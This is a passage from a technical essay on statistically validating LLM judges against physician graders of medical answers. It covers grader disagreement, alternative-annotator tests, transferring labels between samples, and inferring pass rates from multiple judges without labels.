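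A disagreement rate is also a crude summary. *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture Simple Response Variance Then and Now* shows that simple response variance can hide error patterns that are easier to see when the probability of each kind of mistake is considered separately. Physicians who sometimes fail good answers can disagree with each other as often as physicians who sometimes pass bad ones, but the first group's pass rate will be too low and the second's too high.

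### More answers or more graders per answer

If each of $n$ answers gets $r$ grades from different physicians, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nr}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G}.$$

Suppose four physicians have graded 20 answers and have time for 20 more grades. Grading the same answers again would lower the standard error from 0.115 to 0.105, and grading 20 new answers would lower it to 0.086. Grading new answers helps more because it averages out both the graders' mistakes and the differences between answers.

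Grading an answer a second time is better than grading a new one only when answers are expensive to obtain, such as when each requires a long run of an AI agent. With these variances, obtaining an answer would have to cost about three times as much as grading it. The medical answers already exist, so the physicians should mostly grade each answer once and spread the work over as many graders as they can. Some answers still need grades from two physicians to measure how often they disagree.

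Disagreement also limits how much a judge can help. Even a judge that output $\mu_j$ exactly would explain only 0.14/0.24, or 58%, of the variance in single physicians' labels (a squared correlation of 0.58). With its scores, 20 labels could therefore be at most as informative as 48 labels alone.

An evaluator can estimate targets other than the average verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations, so an output may have no single correct rating. Suppose all physicians would pass the same 50 of 100 answers, 60% would pass each of another 20, and none would pass the other 30. The pass rate is 62% by average verdict, 70% by majority vote and 50% if a pass must be unanimous. The evaluator has to choose one of these definitions before collecting labels,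 and more data won't settle the choice.

Such contested outputs are common in some test sets. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement (2026)* examined three test sets that researchers use to validate AI judges of software engineering. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among nine people who rated the readability of code, alpha was only 0.23 overall, and 0.12 on the 45% of items with partial consensus. For summaries of code, alpha was higher, at 0.50 to 0.75, but it fell to about zero on the 3 to 12% of items that were contested.

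In medicine, the choice of grader can change how safe a system looks. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information (2026)* compares grades from clinicians and four AI judges on the same 50 responses. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and most of their errors were in that direction. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient on 16 responses and too strict on one. Correcting a judge with a clinician's labels moves its average grade toward that clinician's.

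### Can a judge stand in for a grader?

If physicians disagree, it seems unfair to expect an LLM judge to agree perfectly with any one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the judge represents a group of graders as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people to grade the same 50 to 100 outputs.

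The evaluator sets aside one physician at a time. For each answer, the evaluator checks how well the judge's verdict matches the remaining physicians' verdicts, and how well the absent physician's does. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as that physician, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the physician does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. A *t*-test then tries to reject

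$$H_0:\ \rho^f\le\rho^h-\varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the human annotators.

They applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, where experts rated summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, and at least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of the ten datasets. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

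The allowance also lets some badly biased judges through. Suppose three physicians and a judge grade the same 100 answers.

| Answers | Physicians | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All pass | Pass |
| 30 | Two pass, one fails (each physician is the exception on 10) | Pass |
| 18 | All fail | Pass |
| 12 | All fail | Fail |

Each physician passes 60 answers and the judge passes 88. Against any one physician, the judge does worse on the 18 answers that only it passed and better on the 10 where that physician disagreed with the other two, so $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. The difference of 0.08 (standard error 0.053) is significantly below 0.2, so the judge beats all three physicians and passes the test. An evaluator who replaced the physicians with the judge would overstate the pass rate by 28 percentage points.

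A newer test would reject this judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the evaluator can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. In the example, disagreement would rise by more than 40%, from 0.42 to 0.59. The test also allows different people to grade different outputs, as they did in 11 of the study's 20 datasets.

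Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, and they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, though picking the prompt by its results favours the models. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. But the test measures agreement between the judge and the humans, so it can't detect mistakes they share.

Correlation also doesn't measure how lenient a judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, AI judges scored essays from Brazil's ENEM exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, one judge scored 30 points higher than human graders, and another scored 189 points lower. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correcting a judge with labels is therefore safer for estimating a pass rate than replacing the labels with a judge that has passed a test.

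All these comparisons need graders who have graded some of the same outputs. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper with that title, reports that when pairs of graders share only 5% of outputs, evaluators would wrongly accept or reject a judge 25% of the time and fail to pick the best of ten judges 65% of the time. These figures need checking against the paper before anyone relies on them, but a simple calculation also shows that a small overlap gives imprecise estimates. If two physicians share 40 of 800 answers and agree on 80% of them, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 68% to 92%. A judge that agrees with physicians 75% of the time could therefore agree with them more or less often than another physician does. With 200 shared answers, the interval would be about 74% to 86%.

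### Specialties that nobody graded

Suppose the system has also answered 2,000 questions in a 41st specialty, medical genetics, and no geneticist was available to grade them. The judge passes 85%. A synthetic estimate is the only option, and the line fitted to the other specialties predicts 0.74. The typical error of this estimate combines the usual distance of a specialty from the line with the uncertainty in the line, $\sqrt{0.0036+0.0007}\approx0.066$, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.87.

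The calculation assumes that genetics is no more likely to fall far from the line than the 40 labelled specialties. To check how well the line predicts specialties that weren't used to fit it, the evaluator can leave out each labelled specialty in turn and predict it from the other 39. This check can favour the wrong method when every domain has labels, but here the actual task is to predict a specialty that has none. The average squared gap between the predictions and the GREG estimates should be about 0.0153. Label noise accounts for 0.0110 of that, which leaves 0.0043, with a standard error of 0.0034. The check could therefore easily put the typical error anywhere from 3 to 9 points.

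This approach fails if specialties lack labels for a reason related to the quality of the answers. Perhaps no geneticist was available because the questions are so hard that few people can grade them. The system probably makes more mistakes on such questions, and the judge probably misses more of them. If the true pass rate were 50% and the judge still passed 85%, the estimate would be 24 points too high. The check would not detect this error, because it uses only specialties that physicians could grade. This is the same problem as non-random labels, except that whole specialties are missing instead of single answers.

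An evaluator who can't label every specialty should therefore choose at random which ones to skip. If specialties were skipped because they were hard to label, the evaluator can check whether the line overestimates pass rates for the labelled specialties that took longest to grade or caused the most disagreement. If it does, it may overestimate the skipped ones too, though extending the trend to genetics would still be a guess. Even five genetics labels would help. The chance that at most one of the five answers passes would be only 2% if the true pass rate were 0.74, but 53% if it were 0.30.

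### Borrowing labels from another sample

Sometimes the only trusted labels come from an earlier system or another hospital. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) discusses the same problem in economics, where researchers measure poverty or forest cover from satellite images but have ground surveys only for another region or year. It describes two assumptions that could justify using such labels.

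*Outcome stability* means that answers with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome in both samples. In the 20 labelled rheumatology answers, physicians passed 69% of those the judge passed and 25% of those it failed. If the judge passes 90% of a new system's answers, the physician pass rate under outcome stability is 0.90 × 0.69 + 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.64.

*Measurement stability* means the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passed 91.7% of the good answers and 62.5% of the bad ones. With an overall pass rate of 0.90, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the share of good answers as (0.90 − 0.625)/0.292 ≈ 0.94.

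From the same data, one assumption thus implies that the new system is slightly better than the old one, which passed 60%, while the other implies that it is nearly perfect. Twenty labels give only rough error rates, but exact ones wouldn't remove the conflict. Dell and Rambachan show that both assumptions can hold only if the two samples have the same true pass rate or the judge is always right. For example, if the judge's error rates stay fixed while the system's true pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, the share of good answers among those the judge passes rises from 69% to 85%, which violates outcome stability.

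Choosing wrongly is costly with a weak judge. Let $\theta_a$ be the old pass rate, $\theta_e$ the new one and $\kappa$ the squared correlation between judge and labels in the old sample. If measurement stability is true but the evaluator assumes outcome stability, the estimate is

$$\theta_a+\kappa(\theta_e-\theta_a).$$

With $\kappa=0.13$, the evaluator would see only 13% of any real change. The opposite mistake is to divide the change by $\kappa$, which exaggerates it almost eightfold.

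Dell and Rambachan suggest choosing between the two assumptions by asking which way causation runs. Burning changes how a field reflects light wherever the field is, so measurement stability is a sensible starting point for satellite images of fires. Phone records only predict poverty, so outcome stability suits them better. A judge reads a finished answer and reacts to its quality, which resembles the satellite case unless the new system's mistakes are harder to spot.

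Measurement stability is partly testable. If it holds, the new scores must be a mixture of the scores that good and bad answers received in the old sample. The rheumatology judge's pass rate must therefore lie between 62.5% and 91.7%, apart from sampling error, and a pass rate of 95% would be evidence against the assumption. A judge that gives graded scores allows a stricter test, because the whole distribution of scores has to fit the mixture. Outcome stability can't be tested without labels from the new sample. For either assumption, the evaluator can work out how large a violation would overturn the conclusion.

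The satellite evidence suggests caution about assuming that predictions transfer. Dell and Rambachan trained a model to predict living standards in Kenya and applied it in Ethiopia, where it lost roughly 80% of its advantage over guessing the average. Losses within Kenya were modest. Labeling a few randomly chosen outputs from the new system would help an AI evaluator more than arguing about which assumption to believe.

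### When no one can say what the right label is

Some qualities, such as the tone of a speech, may have no accepted measurement. Researchers can define such a quality as whatever a particular model outputs for a given prompt. This removes measurement error by definition, but the results then apply only to that model and prompt. Ludwig and colleagues found that a different choice of model or prompt can change a study's conclusions.

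Another approach, which Dawid and Skene developed in 1979, treats several judges' verdicts as imperfect measurements of one hidden truth. Three pass/fail judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the true pass rate and two error rates for each judge. If every judge is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the evaluator can solve for all seven without labels.

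Without labels, the method relies on the assumption that judges err independently. Three copies of the rheumatology judge would agree on every answer, so the method would estimate their error rates at zero and the true pass rate at 85%. Different judges also share mistakes. Dell and Rambachan cite a study of 71 models in which pairs that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. On medical conversations from the test set HealthBench, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found that three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

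Agreement between models can therefore look like reliability. In a pilot study on astronomy questions, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery (2026)* measured agreement between labels using kappa, which also corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.60 between two leading models from different companies but only 0.17 between two human readers.

Independence can be tested where trusted labels exist. Dell and Rambachan tested it on political speeches and bills in Congress, and decisively rejected it for both. They describe a weaker assumption, from Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, that the judges' accuracy and shared errors on the new task stay within some distance of those on tasks with known answers. This gives a range of possible pass rates instead of a single estimate. Evaluators can measure the errors on the old tasks but can't test how far those errors carry over to the new one.

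*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Anne Lundgaard Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve paper, proposes a check that needs no human labels. Hansen doubts that human labels are always a reliable standard, partly because an earlier study estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. In her method, a model labels a text, for example as positive or negative news, and then writes many new texts from that label. The label counts as valid if the new texts resemble the original about as closely as they resemble each other.

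The evaluator can test two conditions that guard against circularity. When the model writes a text from a label and then labels that text, it should recover the original label. Texts written from different labels should also be clearly different. Hansen found that larger and more recent models met these conditions more often. She acknowledges that the tests would miss errors that exactly offset each other, such as a model swapping positive and negative both when it writes texts and when it labels them. She considers this very unlikely.

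For sentiment it probably is, but a similar failure seems quite likely for the correctness of medical answers. Suppose a model wrongly treats a certain drug as safe in pregnancy. It would pass an answer that recommends the drug, and if asked to write a correct answer to the same question, it would also recommend the drug. The two texts would match, and the model could meet both conditions, because the same error affects both its grading and its writing.
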